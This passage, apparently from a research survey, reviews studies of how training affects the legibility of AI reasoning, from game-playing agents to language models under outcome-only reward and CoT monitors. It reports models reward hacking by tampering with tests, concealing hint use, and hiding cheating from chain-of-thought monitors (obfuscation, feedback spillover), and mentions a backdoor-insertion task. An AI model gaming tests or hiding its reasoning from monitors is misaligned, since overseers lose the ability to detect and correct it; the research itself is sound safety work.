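Hanabi players almost need a code because they cannot see their own cards. In Overcooked, a cooking game, both players can see the whole kitchen, yet self-play still produces habits that strangers find hard to work with. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and deliver it on a plate. They compared self-play agents with agents trained alongside a model that imitated people. The self-play agents did very well when paired with themselves but far worse with a second model that imitated people, which neither kind of agent had trained with.

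In one kitchen with two pots, the self-play agents used only the top one. If a person started filling the bottom pot, the agent waited for a soup that never came. In a ring-shaped kitchen, agents always moved clockwise for some tasks and anticlockwise for others, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

When 60 recruits played with the agents, those trained with the human model again did best overall, but by a smaller margin. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people narrowed the gap by learning the agents' habits, which the imitator could not do. If so, people can adapt to an opaque partner, at least when they can watch it repeat its behavior for a few minutes in the game's small kitchen.

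Some of these failures occur because an agent that has practised only with itself has seen a narrow range of situations and can fail in any other. *OvercookedV2* (2025) describes agents that stopped making progress when a person left plates on several counters, even in the simplest kitchen. They stood in corners or kept picking up and putting down the same onion. Such failures have little to do with conventions, so a poor score with people is weaker evidence of a private convention in Overcooked than in Hanabi.

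Carroll and colleagues wondered whether training one agent in many kitchens would force it to learn more general habits. It helps, but Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, found that it doesn't stop conventions from forming. In a task where two agents had to meet at one of two goals, self-play agents trained on many goal positions coped with new positions but did worse with new partners. In Overcooked, self-play agents trained in many kitchens still differed in what they did when holding an onion just below a pot, with some preferring to move left and others to use the pot.

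Zhang and colleagues then trained an agent with a population of these partners, across many kitchens. In games with 73 people, it scored higher than agents trained by five rival methods, and the people also rated it the most adaptable. In an earlier study with 25 people, *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), training an agent with deliberately varied conventions also helped, and people scored higher with the resulting agent than with an expert human partner.

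### Robots that make their goals obvious

Training with varied partners makes an agent's habits less private, but it does not reward the agent for being understood. Roboticists have tried to reward that directly. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) calls motion predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can work it out from the motion. This kind of legibility is narrower than the kind applied to a chain of thought, since it concerns only the goal and not whether the observer can spot errors.

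The most predictable movement is not always the one that makes its goal clear soonest. Suppose a robot arm is reaching for the right-hand of two cups close together. A straight reach is the most predictable, but for most of the way it could be heading for either cup. Swinging out to the right first takes longer and looks odd to someone who already knows the goal, but it shows much sooner which cup the arm is reaching for.

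Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, had a planning algorithm maximise a measure of how well an observer could infer the goal of a motion. They also limited how far the motion could stray from what people would expect. Within that limit, novice observers found the goal easier to infer. The measure was only a model of an observer, and maximising it beyond the limit produced exaggerated motion that confused real observers and made them less confident about the goal. Training a language model with another model as its reader carries the same risk.

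In the thesis *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) also tested legible and predictable motion in a physical task shared by a person and a robot. It improved the team's performance and people's trust and comfort. A slower path for the arm can therefore be worthwhile if the person beside it no longer has to wait to see where it is going.

### AlphaGo, AlphaZero and ideas that are merely hard

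In competitive games like Go and chess, an agent has no partner to share a private code with, and the rules fix what each move does. People still struggle to understand why the strongest programs choose the moves they do. In AlphaGo's 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, its 37th move in one game surprised both Lee and the commentators, who could not see why it was a good move.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested whether people can learn such ideas. They used AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned chess by self-play, without human games. They searched its activations for patterns that accompanied a plan lasting several moves. They kept only patterns that contained something absent from the equivalent patterns for human games and that helped another AI agent that did not already know the idea.

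The researchers turned the surviving patterns into chess puzzles for four top grandmasters. In one position, most players would capture on h5 with a rook and keep attacking on that side of the board. AlphaZero instead moved its queen to c1 to regroup on the other side. After studying examples of AlphaZero's choices, all four grandmasters found more of its moves than before.

This is encouraging, but the grandmasters saw only ideas that another program could learn, so the study does not show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. They also worked from examples, without an explanation in words, and Schut and colleagues relied on the grandmasters' exceptional ability to see the pattern. An ordinary player might have learned little from the same puzzles.

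AlphaZero and the Hanabi agents need different remedies for their opacity. A Hanabi code is easy to understand once someone explains it, and training can often remove it with little loss in performance because another code would have worked as well. AlphaZero's queen move was better than the move people would have made, so replacing it with something familiar would have meant playing worse chess. The only alternative was for people to learn to understand it. Private shorthand in a language model's chain of thought would be more like the Hanabi code, while a proof that uses an unfamiliar method would be more like the queen move.

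### Starting from human play or human language

A language model rewarded only for its answers is in much the same position as an agent in self-play, because its reward doesn't depend on whether any other reader can follow its chain of thought. However, most of the game agents started with random behaviour, so they had no human conventions to lose. They also had very few signals available, which made codes useful. A Hanabi player can give only ten different hints, whereas a language model can write at length in words that already have meanings.

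Dizdarević and colleagues ran the most useful comparison, because their agents started from human play. They first trained a Hanabi agent to imitate people, then improved it by self-play with a KL penalty for departing from the imitation, using a different penalty weight in each run. They tested how often each agent correctly predicted a person's move in games it had not seen. The original imitation agent predicted 67% of moves correctly.

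| Weight on the penalty | Human moves predicted | Perfect scores in 5,000 games with itself |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 143 |
| 0.01 | 43% | 247 |
| 0.08 | 57% | 1,351 |
| 0.20 | 63% | 1,821 |
| 0.70 | 67% | 1,166 |

The agent trained without the penalty started from human play but abandoned much of it. Its average score with itself was higher than the imitator's, but the two played badly together. It also did no better than the agents with a moderate penalty, which stayed closer to human play and got many more perfect scores. This departure from human play looks more like drift than selection, although the penalty may also have helped by keeping training away from poor strategies. The penalty weights are not comparable with DeepSeek's coefficient of 0.001, because the two objectives have different scales.

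Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, trained small language models on 5,808 human negotiations in English over books, hats and balls, then used reinforcement learning to improve their negotiating. When both negotiators learned at once, their messages diverged from human language. To prevent this, the researchers kept one negotiator fixed as a model trained only to imitate people, and followed every four reinforcement learning updates to the other with one update on human dialogues.

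The resulting model could still converse with people, though it was slightly worse than the imitator at predicting what they would write. Lewis and colleagues note that this may be because it bargained differently, not because its English was worse. Its average score rose from 5.4 to 7.1 out of 10 against the fixed partner but fell from 4.7 to 4.3 against people, who reached a deal with it less often. Some of what it learned therefore worked only on the fixed partner, even though that partner's language was readable.

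Today's language models start with a far better command of language, and some self-play methods limit how far training moves the model from that starting point. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025), for example, starts from a pretrained model and uses a KL penalty to keep the trained model close to the original. Modern models can still develop private codes. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026), models developed ways of describing pictures to each other that outside observers found hard to interpret. The models were explicitly prompted to do this, so the result is evidence that they are able to develop such codes but not that they tend to.

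Sharing a language does not settle every convention either. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) gave the cat-and-dog game to released language models and told them to aim for a good score with unfamiliar partners. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, described any code as arbitrary, then turned on the light to mean "cat". GPT-5.2, playing Bob, interpreted the light's natural meaning as "dog". Pairs of different models scored well below the 5 points that removing the barrier would have guaranteed.

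The models did worse when told that their partner was an identical copy. GPT-5.2 removed the barrier in about 5% of games, down from about 75%. It usually turned on the light whichever animal it saw, so even a copy could not have learned anything from the signal. Ordinary meanings did help in some other games. In one, the models wrote programs to play for them. They independently matched letters to numbers in alphabetical order, and their programs coordinated almost perfectly.

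None of these models had trained on the game, so outcome-only reward did not cause their failures. But the failures suggest that a model can treat an arbitrary code as obvious even when it reasons in plain English. When Hayler and colleagues added a short rule against arbitrary conventions to the prompts, the models consistently removed the barrier. The rule also made them too cautious in games where they needed to establish a convention as they played.

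## Training experiments that reward language models only for correct answers

Researchers can study how outcome-only reward affects a language model's reasoning by comparing its chains of thought before and after such training. In some experiments so far, the written reasoning became vague or stopped affecting the answer, while in others it became easier to monitor, at least for a while. Most of the models had between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, small enough for a university group to train many times.

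### Measuring causal importance and sufficiency

Yu and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons, using two measures. The first, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), captures how much the answer depends on the text before it. The researchers take a finished chain of T tokens, keep only the first k, and make the model answer immediately. Write p(k) for the probability that the model then gives its original answer, and p(T) for the same probability after the whole chain. Then

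CIR = (1/T) × the sum of JS(p(k), p(T)) over k = 1, 2, ..., T

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two biased coins whose chances of heads are the two probabilities. It is the average of each coin's KL divergence from a coin with the average probability of heads. With base-2 logarithms, it ranges from 0, when the probabilities are equal, to 1.

Suppose the model that wrote sample A, the clear solution to the odd-numbers question, gives 2500 a probability of 0.1 for the first three quarters of the text and 0.9 for the last quarter. The divergence between 0.1 and 0.9 is 0.53, so the CIR is 0.75 × 0.53, or about 0.40. If the model had given 2500 a probability of 0.9 throughout, the CIR would be 0.

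The second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), captures whether the text alone leads to an answer. The researchers delete the answer from the chain and ask a verifier, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, to follow what remains, once with the question and once without it:

SR = 1 if the verifier gives the same answer both times, and 0 otherwise

Sample A should pass, because a verifier that has never seen the question can still multiply 25 by 100, while Sample B ("odds h50 sqf") should fail. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that SR is a lenient test, since a chain can pass with steps missing. SR also doesn't check whether the steps are right, so a low score is stronger evidence than a high one.

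### Forty tasks before and after training

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to follow instructions but had not been through RLVR, on 40 kinds of puzzle from the Reasoning Gym collection, including small sudokus, matrix operations and letter counting. Each kind had 20,000 training examples, and the model could write up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning.

CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. On 18 tasks CIR finished below 0.1, so the model's answer was more or less fixed before it wrote any reasoning. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Among tasks with smaller improvements, SR fell on 63%.

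The text stayed readable but became empty, which left an overseer nothing to check. For futoshiki, a number puzzle with inequality signs between the cells, the model wrote only that the player needs to find the correct number for each cell. When asked to apply a series of operations to a matrix, it listed the operations but carried out none of them.

The model's size made some difference. The 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 finished with low SR and CIR on most tasks. With the 7-billion-parameter version, SR generally improved, but CIR still ended near zero on some tasks, which means the larger model wrote clearer reasoning but did not always use it.

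### Reasoning the model did not need

Yu and colleagues suspected that the model could solve many of these puzzles without reasoning, so they trained it again on the same tasks but made it answer immediately. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, the model that wrote out reasoning was on average 5 points less accurate than the one that didn't. On tasks where either measure ended high, it was 18 points more accurate.

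This fits the necessity argument, because training kept the reasoning informative mainly where it helped the model reach the answer. The same thing happened on the hardest MATH competition problems, where accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42.

The essay *Vestigial reasoning in RL* suggests that some patterns in a model's chain of thought serve no purpose and persist because they coincided with high reward during training. In its example, a model decides loan applications, and the hidden rule might be to approve anyone who mentions being Canadian. If the model happened to remark on income before a rewarded approval, training would reinforce the remark along with the approval. The remark could remain as a habit even after the model had learned to react to the word "Canadian" directly.

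Higher scores on the two measures do not guarantee sound reasoning either. Yu and colleagues print one chain from the MATH run to illustrate the trained model's longer, more detailed reasoning. The problem asks for the area of the region where y is at least |x| and at most 3 − |x|. This region is a square standing on one corner, and its area is 4.5. The model described a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), whose area is also 4.5. A careful reader could find the mistake by drawing the graph, but the solution would still receive full reward under outcome-only training because its final answer is correct.

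### Worked examples and added rewards

Yu and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, they took eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero and had a stronger model, OpenAI's o3-mini, write explanations as if for a student. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to imitate a few of these, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and then ran RLVR as before. The explanations used for SFT left out the final answers. The scores after RLVR were roughly as follows:

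| Worked examples used first | Causal importance (CIR) | Sufficiency (SR) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Even two worked examples stopped the decline. Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without examples and reached 50% to 63% with the larger sets. This is probably because the model rarely produced step-by-step solutions to these puzzles by itself, so reinforcement learning had few to reinforce.

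The kind of training example matters as well as the number. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on different chess examples before giving them the same reinforcement learning. One version learned to name the best move immediately. Another learned to write out the best line of play for the next four to six moves, counting both sides, and then estimate how much it would gain. After reinforcement learning, the two versions played about equally well. However, the first often chose good moves unrelated to the reasoning it had just written, while the second version's moves mostly agreed with its reasoning. The researchers suggest that the first version had strong intuitions about chess but was poor at putting them into words.

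In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), a model trained with reinforcement learning without first imitating examples of written reasoning became incoherent partway through training. It ended up repeating three or four sentences before each answer but still received the reward for correct formatting. Models that had first imitated such examples stayed coherent under the same algorithm, but under a different algorithm, a model prepared this way wrote less and less reasoning as training went on.

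Yu and colleagues' second remedy needs no worked examples. They added one of their measures to the reward:

reward = correctness + α × SR, or reward = correctness + β × CIR

A weight of 1 worked best in both cases. Rewarding either measure generally raised the other too. The reasoning became more informative while accuracy stayed at the level of ordinary RLVR, which suggests drift rather than selection. To check whether the model was just copying the question into its chain, the researchers scored the chains again after removing any paraphrase of the question, and the improvement remained.

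The printed examples are less reassuring. One puzzle asks for the smallest number of swaps that would make a string of ones and zeros alternate. The model trained with the CIR reward filled two lists with arbitrary-looking three-digit numbers and answered 557. The model trained with the SR reward worked out that two patterns each needed ten swaps, then concluded that the minimum was −1. Neither chain makes sense, although both contain the concrete steps that the added rewards encourage. An answer can depend on a chain of reasoning and follow from it even when the reasoning is nonsense.

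A similar remedy failed on models that take images as well as text. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) found that reinforcement learning often made such models' reasoning less faithful as training progressed. When the models were rewarded only for correct answers that their chain of thought supported, they converged on shortcuts. The paper concludes that this approach needs a starting model that can already tell valid signals from misleading ones.

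### When monitoring becomes easier

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) provides the best evidence that outcome-only training can help overseers. The researchers started with Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning written by R1, so both models had already learned to write long chains of thought. They trained copies of each model for 800 steps on mathematics, code, science, instruction following or a mixture, rewarding only task success and correct formatting.

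Most of their tests insert a hint into a question and see whether a monitor can tell from the chain of thought that the hint affected the response. The score is

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of affected cases that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of unaffected cases that it does not flag. A monitor that is right 80% of the time on both kinds of case scores 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8). A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that guesses at random scores at most 0.25 on average.

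| Training data | Gain in first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Everything except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

These are averages over the two models and several kinds of test question. Monitorability rose early with every kind of data, then mostly stalled. The early figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because each is the largest gain in the first 300 steps, and random variation alone would make that positive. The averages also obscure cases where monitorability fell. Training Qwen3-4B on science made it slightly less monitorable on science questions and much less monitorable on code.

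Instruction-following data, which trains a model to obey explicit constraints, helped most consistently. Training on it for 600 steps after a run on the other subjects raised the best score from 0.54 to 0.64 for Qwen3-4B and from 0.42 to 0.57 for the smaller model.

Greater ability does not explain these gains. When trained only on instruction following, the smaller model became more monitorable even though it became substantially worse at its tasks. Across the checkpoints, ability and monitorability were positively correlated in some subjects and negatively in others, and the pattern differed between the two models.

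Xiong and colleagues also looked for the cause of the gains. Monitorability tended to be higher when the model's responses were less varied, perhaps because the model had settled on a few standard patterns that a monitor could read easily. It was also higher when the model directed more of its attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens, to the question. It was lower when there was more attention from the answer to the reasoning.

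This last result matters because the hints are in the question, so a model that attends closely to the question may mention a hint more often without relying more on its own reasoning. The researchers warn that this could create a false sense of monitorability. As a check, they altered the conclusion of a draft chain of thought and measured whether the answer changed to match. For Qwen3-4B, this test largely agreed with the first. For the smaller model, the two tests agreed well in mathematics but inconsistently elsewhere.

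Two further results complicate the theory. Pressure to be brief should encourage shorthand, but when the smaller model trained on mathematics, raising its response limit from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens lowered its average monitorability score from 0.36 to 0.29. The 4,096-token limit may have been too generous to encourage shorthand and may only have discouraged rambling. Monitorability was also lower on harder test questions, although harder problems should force more reasoning into the text. The hint probably explains this, because a model that cannot solve a problem can copy the suggested answer without reasoning.

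### Concealed hints at four stages of training

Developers rarely use RLVR alone, so changes that people blame on it may come from another stage of training. Dhoot examined this using OLMo-3, an open model with published checkpoints from pretraining, SFT, direct preference optimization (DPO) and RLVR. DPO trains a model on pairs of responses, making the preferred response in each pair more likely.

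Dhoot planted a wrong answer in the metadata of 100 multiple-choice questions that the pretrained model could usually answer, and ran each question 20 times at each stage. Dhoot then used a language model to judge how often the tested model gave the planted answer and, when it did, whether its chain of thought concealed the reason.

The pretrained model followed the hint about one time in ten. Its concealment score was the highest of the four, but mostly because it rambled or repeated the question. After SFT, it followed the hint nearly twice as often but concealed this in only 43% of cases. In about half of the responses, it worked out the right answer, noted that the hint didn't match, and gave the hinted answer anyway.

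DPO raised concealment back above 50%. The model often dropped a minus sign or changed a constant so that its working appeared to lead to the planted answer. RLVR then left concealment about the same but reduced hint-taking to its lowest level, so concealed hint-taking became rarer overall.

In this model, training on preferences did more harm to the disclosure of hints than outcome-only reward did. The study covers only one model and one simple hint. It also applied RLVR last, when the model was already leaving out most of the hints it used, so it doesn't show how RLVR would have affected the model right after SFT, when it disclosed more of them.

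### Tests for a private language

None of these results involves reasoning that is correct and useful but hard for others to read. The clearest sign of such reasoning in ordinary RLVR is switching between languages, which is a mild one. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, counted switches between Chinese and English on 500 mathematics problems. When the problems were in Chinese, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct switched languages on 9% of them, while QwQ-32B-Preview, a model from the same family trained with RLVR, switched on 77%.

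The researchers also found, in checkpoints from a smaller model's training run, that responses that mixed languages were right more often than single-language responses to the same question. GRPO therefore reinforced them, and mixing increased as training went on. When the researchers prevented QwQ-32B-Preview from using English, its accuracy on the Chinese versions of the problems fell by 5.6 points. Some of this loss could have come from forcing the model to write in an unfamiliar way. The same restriction improved accuracy on problems from the Chinese college entrance examination, so the model also mixed languages where it didn't help.

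DeepSeek reported language mixing in R1-Zero and trained the later R1 with a reward for keeping to one language, but Li, Xin and colleagues found more mixing in R1 than in R1-Zero. They suggest that how they generated the text may explain the difference. A bilingual reader can follow most of the mixed text, which often uses an English technical term in a Chinese sentence.

*Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty* describes a deliberate attempt to produce something more opaque. The experimenter rewarded the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B for solving mathematics problems with reasoning that did not look like mathematics or English. A second model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, rated the illegibility of each chain from 0 to 1. In one version, the reward for a correctly formatted response was

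0.5 + illegibility × (1 + correctness)

A clear and correct solution earned a reward of 0.5, complete gibberish with a wrong answer earned 1.5, and complete gibberish with a right answer earned 2.5. The prompt also told the model that its reasoning could be weird.

The model never produced reasoning that was both illegible and useful. Against a weak version of the rater, it wrote a long stretch of nonsense and then solved the problem in plain English. Against a stronger version, it wrote nearly the same string of filler words for every problem. After about 4,000 steps and a billion generated tokens, its accuracy was still far below that of models that wrote very short, legible reasoning.

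This result is evidence that a useful private language is hard to discover, even when the reward directly encourages one. The reason may be that a model this small never produces a working code by chance. The experimenter advises taking the result "with a big grain of salt" because the model was weak and the search for good training settings was limited. One reader predicted that developing such a code would require a model ten to a thousand times larger.

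### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict between Yu and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues comes from their different starting models. Yu and colleagues' main experiment used a model that had not yet learned to write long chains of thought, while Xiong and colleagues used two models that had. When Yu and colleagues gave their model a few hundred worked examples before RLVR, its reasoning improved during RLVR as well.

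The tasks differ too. Many of Yu and colleagues' puzzles turned out not to need written reasoning, so models could earn the reward without keeping it informative. Results can also depend on the measure. A model that always admits to using a hint, but whose written reasoning plays no part in its other answers, would do well on Xiong and colleagues' main test and badly on CIR. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) looked only at chains that ended in correct answers and found that GRPO made unfaithful steps in them more common, so accuracy can rise while the reasoning behind correct answers gets worse.

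It is risky to extrapolate from these results to the largest models, whose reasoning could be easier or harder to follow than the results imply. Yu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model suggests that larger models are better at explaining themselves. But larger models can also solve more problems without writing anything, so more of the reasoning they do write could be empty, and they may be better at finding a useful shorthand. Xiong and colleagues' runs lasted 800 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero, and most of the gains had stalled well before the end. Slow drift could easily go unnoticed in runs that short.

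Puzzles with a single checkable answer also leave out much of what frontier models now train on, such as long tasks for agents. These experiments used formulas or other models, rather than people, to judge the reasoning. The results are compatible with the illegible passages researchers have found in some released models, and with an OpenAI experiment in which people struggled to check the solutions of a model trained only for correctness.

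## Training experiments in which the reward also touches the text

Outcome-only reward does not depend on what a model writes in its reasoning, so a developer might also reward reasoning that looks good. For example, a second model could read the chain of thought and lower the reward whenever it finds something objectionable, such as a plan to cheat. The model being trained can avoid this penalty either by dropping the plan or by keeping it and no longer writing about it. The second case is obfuscation, a change in the written reasoning that hides a behaviour without stopping it.

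### Indifference and pressure to hide

Much of the evidence concerns reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of doing what the developers wanted. Suppose a programming task is too hard for the model to solve honestly, but it can cheat on the tests that decide its reward. It samples four responses (invented for illustration), and the GRPO formula gives the advantage of each.

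| Response | Reward for passing tests | Advantage | Reward if the monitor must also find nothing | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats and writes about it | 1 | +1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Cheats without mentioning it | 1 | +1 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Tries honestly and fails | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Tries honestly and fails | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.58 |

Outcome-only reward encourages cheating here but does not reward the model for hiding it. Once the monitor affects the reward, training reinforces cheating only when the model conceals it.

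The earlier two-style calculation for shorthand and prose shows how strong this pressure is. Suppose the model starts with one concealed cheat for every 99 open ones. Outcome-only reward leaves that ratio unchanged on average. With a monitor that catches every open cheat, concealed cheating earns 1 more in reward than open cheating and becomes as common after about 5 unit steps. Shorthand with a ten-point advantage in accuracy took 46 steps to become as common as prose.

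If one of the four responses had solved the task honestly, it would also have earned a reward of 1, and the penalty would have left it with a higher score than open cheating. The same penalty can therefore make a model more honest on tasks it can solve and more likely to hide its cheating on tasks it can't.

### The first demonstration

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) were the first to demonstrate obfuscation experimentally, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They began with a frontier model that was learning to program under a reward that did not depend on its reasoning. The model discovered two ways of cheating that worked on nearly every task. GPT-4o, a weaker model used as a monitor, caught 95% of these cheats when it could read the chain of thought, but only 60% when it saw just the actions and outputs. OpenAI notes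 that models like this often write explicit statements of intent, such as "Let's hack".

In the main experiment, the researchers trained a less advanced agent to repair small programs so that all their tests passed. They told the agent not to edit the tests but did not block it from doing so. To detect cheating, they restored the original tests and ran them again.

An agent rewarded only for passing the tests cheated more and more as training went on. Its chain of thought showed this plainly, and halfway through training, a monitor that read only that text caught almost all of the cheating.

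The researchers then trained another agent that earned its reward only if it passed the tests and did not trigger the monitor. This agent wrote more genuine solutions and cheated less overall, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor now caught almost none of it. In a typical case, the reasoning read like ordinary work on the problem, and the agent then cheated.

Early in training, the penalty produced more genuine solutions and no more cheating than before. About a quarter of the way through, cheating that the monitor did not flag began to rise quickly. A developer who could see this rise would stop training there. Baker and colleagues could see it because they had designed the tasks to reveal one simple kind of cheating. In most real training, the monitor might be the only measure available, and it would not have shown the problem.

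They also tried using the monitor only as a filter, drawing up to 32 solutions from an agent and keeping the first one the monitor accepted. Midway through training, the agent trained without the penalty often produced none that the monitor accepted. This is inconvenient, but the developer can at least see that something is wrong.

The experiment made it fairly easy for the agent to hide its cheating. The monitor could not see the agent's actions, which would have revealed the cheating, and the cheats were simple enough to carry out without planning them in writing. The necessity argument implies that a more elaborate cheat would be harder to keep out of the text. Baker and colleagues accept this, but expect models to become capable of more complex cheating without legible reasoning.

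Baker and colleagues recommend leaving the chain of thought free of strong pressure, even if the resulting model is somewhat less capable or costs more to run. They call this a monitorability tax. Their advice conflicts with a common view of process supervision, which rewards the individual steps of a solution as well as its result. Many researchers have considered process supervision safer than outcome-only reward because it trains a model to use reasoning that people endorse, and Baker and colleagues count a monitor's penalty as a form of it. If a developer doesn't want users to see the raw reasoning, another model can summarise it for them.

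### When penalties on the output reach the reasoning

A developer who follows this advice will still want to penalise bad final outputs. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that such penalties can also obfuscate the reasoning, even when the monitor is never shown it. The effect, which some researchers call feedback spillover, has two mechanisms.

The effect of a penalty on a model's final report may generalise to its chain of thought, because the same parameters produce both. Suppose a model cheats and admits it in the report. Penalising the report makes such admissions less likely, and the model may learn not to mention cheating anywhere.

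The other mechanism arises because the model writes its reasoning first and bases its report on it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model admits the cheating in its report 80% of the time when its reasoning mentions it and 20% of the time when it doesn't. If the penalty for an admission is one point, responses whose reasoning mentions the cheating lose 0.8 points on average, and the others lose 0.2. Training applies the whole response's advantage to the reasoning too, so it favours reasoning that omits the cheating just as if that reasoning received a direct bonus of 0.6 points.

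In early experiments, penalising a model's output easily changed its chain of thought too. Researchers trained the small model Qwen3-4B on a puzzle about which objects set off a detector, and penalised it for using the word "detector" in its output. In some runs the word also disappeared from the chain of thought. This proves little by itself, since the model could still describe the same idea in other words.

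A more worrying result came from a different task, in which the researchers had altered the target answer so that the model could pass only by looking it up or tampering with the checking program. They used another model to penalise outputs that talked about reading the program. The model then mentioned reading it less often in its reasoning as well, but kept reading it. Runs with the penalty passed 11 percentage points less often than runs without it. A single run that lasted four times as long recovered part of the loss, which suggests that more training might narrow the gap further.

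Each mechanism has a different possible remedy. To stop generalisation, a developer can have one model write the reasoning and another write the output, so that a penalty on the output no longer changes the parameters behind the reasoning. In the detector puzzle, this sometimes kept the word in the chain of thought, but results varied widely between runs. This is to be expected, because a separate reasoning model can still learn that leaving the word out leads to better-scoring outputs if its reward includes the penalty. To prevent this, the developer can apply the penalty only to the output tokens and train the reasoning on task success alone.

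*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* tests two mitigations for the two mechanisms and finds a Pareto improvement over regular training, with no need to trade task performance for monitorability. The result is encouraging for developers willing to change the training algorithm, but nearly every released model has had some training on how its outputs look.

Baker and colleagues had listed this leak among several indirect pressures on the chain of thought. A penalty for long reasoning might lead the model to do some of its reasoning outside the text. If users see summaries of the reasoning and choose the response they prefer, their choices could reward reasoning that reads well. Using a monitor to find and repair faulty training tasks also exerts a slight pressure, because the developer repairs only the faults the monitor finds, and the model can keep earning reward by hiding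 its cheating on the rest. Baker and colleagues had seen no evidence of this last effect, but it would be hard to notice.

### Predicting which rewards cause obfuscation

A reward that depends on the chain of thought does not always lead to obfuscation. For example, DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language gave R1 no obvious reason to hide anything. Researchers have since proposed a framework for predicting, before training, whether a model will obfuscate. It divides the total reward into an output reward, which depends only on the final output, and a CoT reward, which depends only on the chain of thought. The output reward shapes the computation the model does to produce a good output, while the CoT reward shapes the words it writes along the way. Obfuscation becomes likely when no honest description of that computation would score well on the CoT reward.

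| Relation between the two rewards | Definition | Example | Predicted effect on monitorability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Writing text that earns the CoT reward makes the model do work that also improves its output | Rewarding logically sound steps | Rises |
| Orthogonal | Some text earns the CoT reward and also describes the work accurately | Rewarding reasoning in capital letters | Stays the same |
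| In conflict | Text that earns the CoT reward cannot describe the work that the output reward requires | Penalising talk of cheating when only cheating passes the tests | Falls |

The rewards in the second row don't hinder oversight. For example, a model that has to write in capitals can still say that it is about to cheat. Rewards for solutions that others can check are meant to fall in the first row.

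The researchers tested the framework on two tasks. In one, a model kept track of a series of coin flips while a monitor looked for reasoning about the coin. In the other, the model put a backdoor, or hidden weakness, into a program while a monitor looked for reasoning about the backdoor. They used both ordinary reinforcement learning and a method that does not change the model's parameters but lets it learn within its prompt.

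Monitorability collapsed when the rewards conflicted and stayed high when they were aligned or orthogonal. A length penalty conflicted with the coin task because it forced the model to use abbreviations that no longer showed clearly what it was tracking. This supports the prediction that pressure to be brief encourages shorthand, at least on a task where the model needs to write out its steps. The evidence that conflicting rewards reduce monitorability is stronger than the evidence that aligned rewards improve it.

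Conflicting rewards were also much harder to optimise. The researchers attribute this to models' strong initial tendency to reason openly. They think this tendency may explain why some earlier experiments found no obfuscation despite an incentive for it. It is also consistent with the failed attempt to train Qwen2.5-1.5B to reason illegibly, although that model may have been too weak to learn to do so.

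The framework is useful, but a developer will not always be able to apply it. A penalty on talk of cheating is harmless if the tests are sound, but it conflicts dangerously with the output reward if cheating is the only way to pass them. In OpenAI's frontier run, nobody knew about some of the flaws until the model had exploited them. Spillover can also change the reasoning when there is no CoT reward to classify.

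### The KL penalty as a pressure on the text

The KL penalty can help keep reasoning readable, but it might also encourage obfuscation. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained open models at UK AISI on programming tasks with deliberate loopholes. In the relevant runs, they told the models about the loopholes, asked the models not to use them, and stressed that the written reasoning must be faithful to the output.

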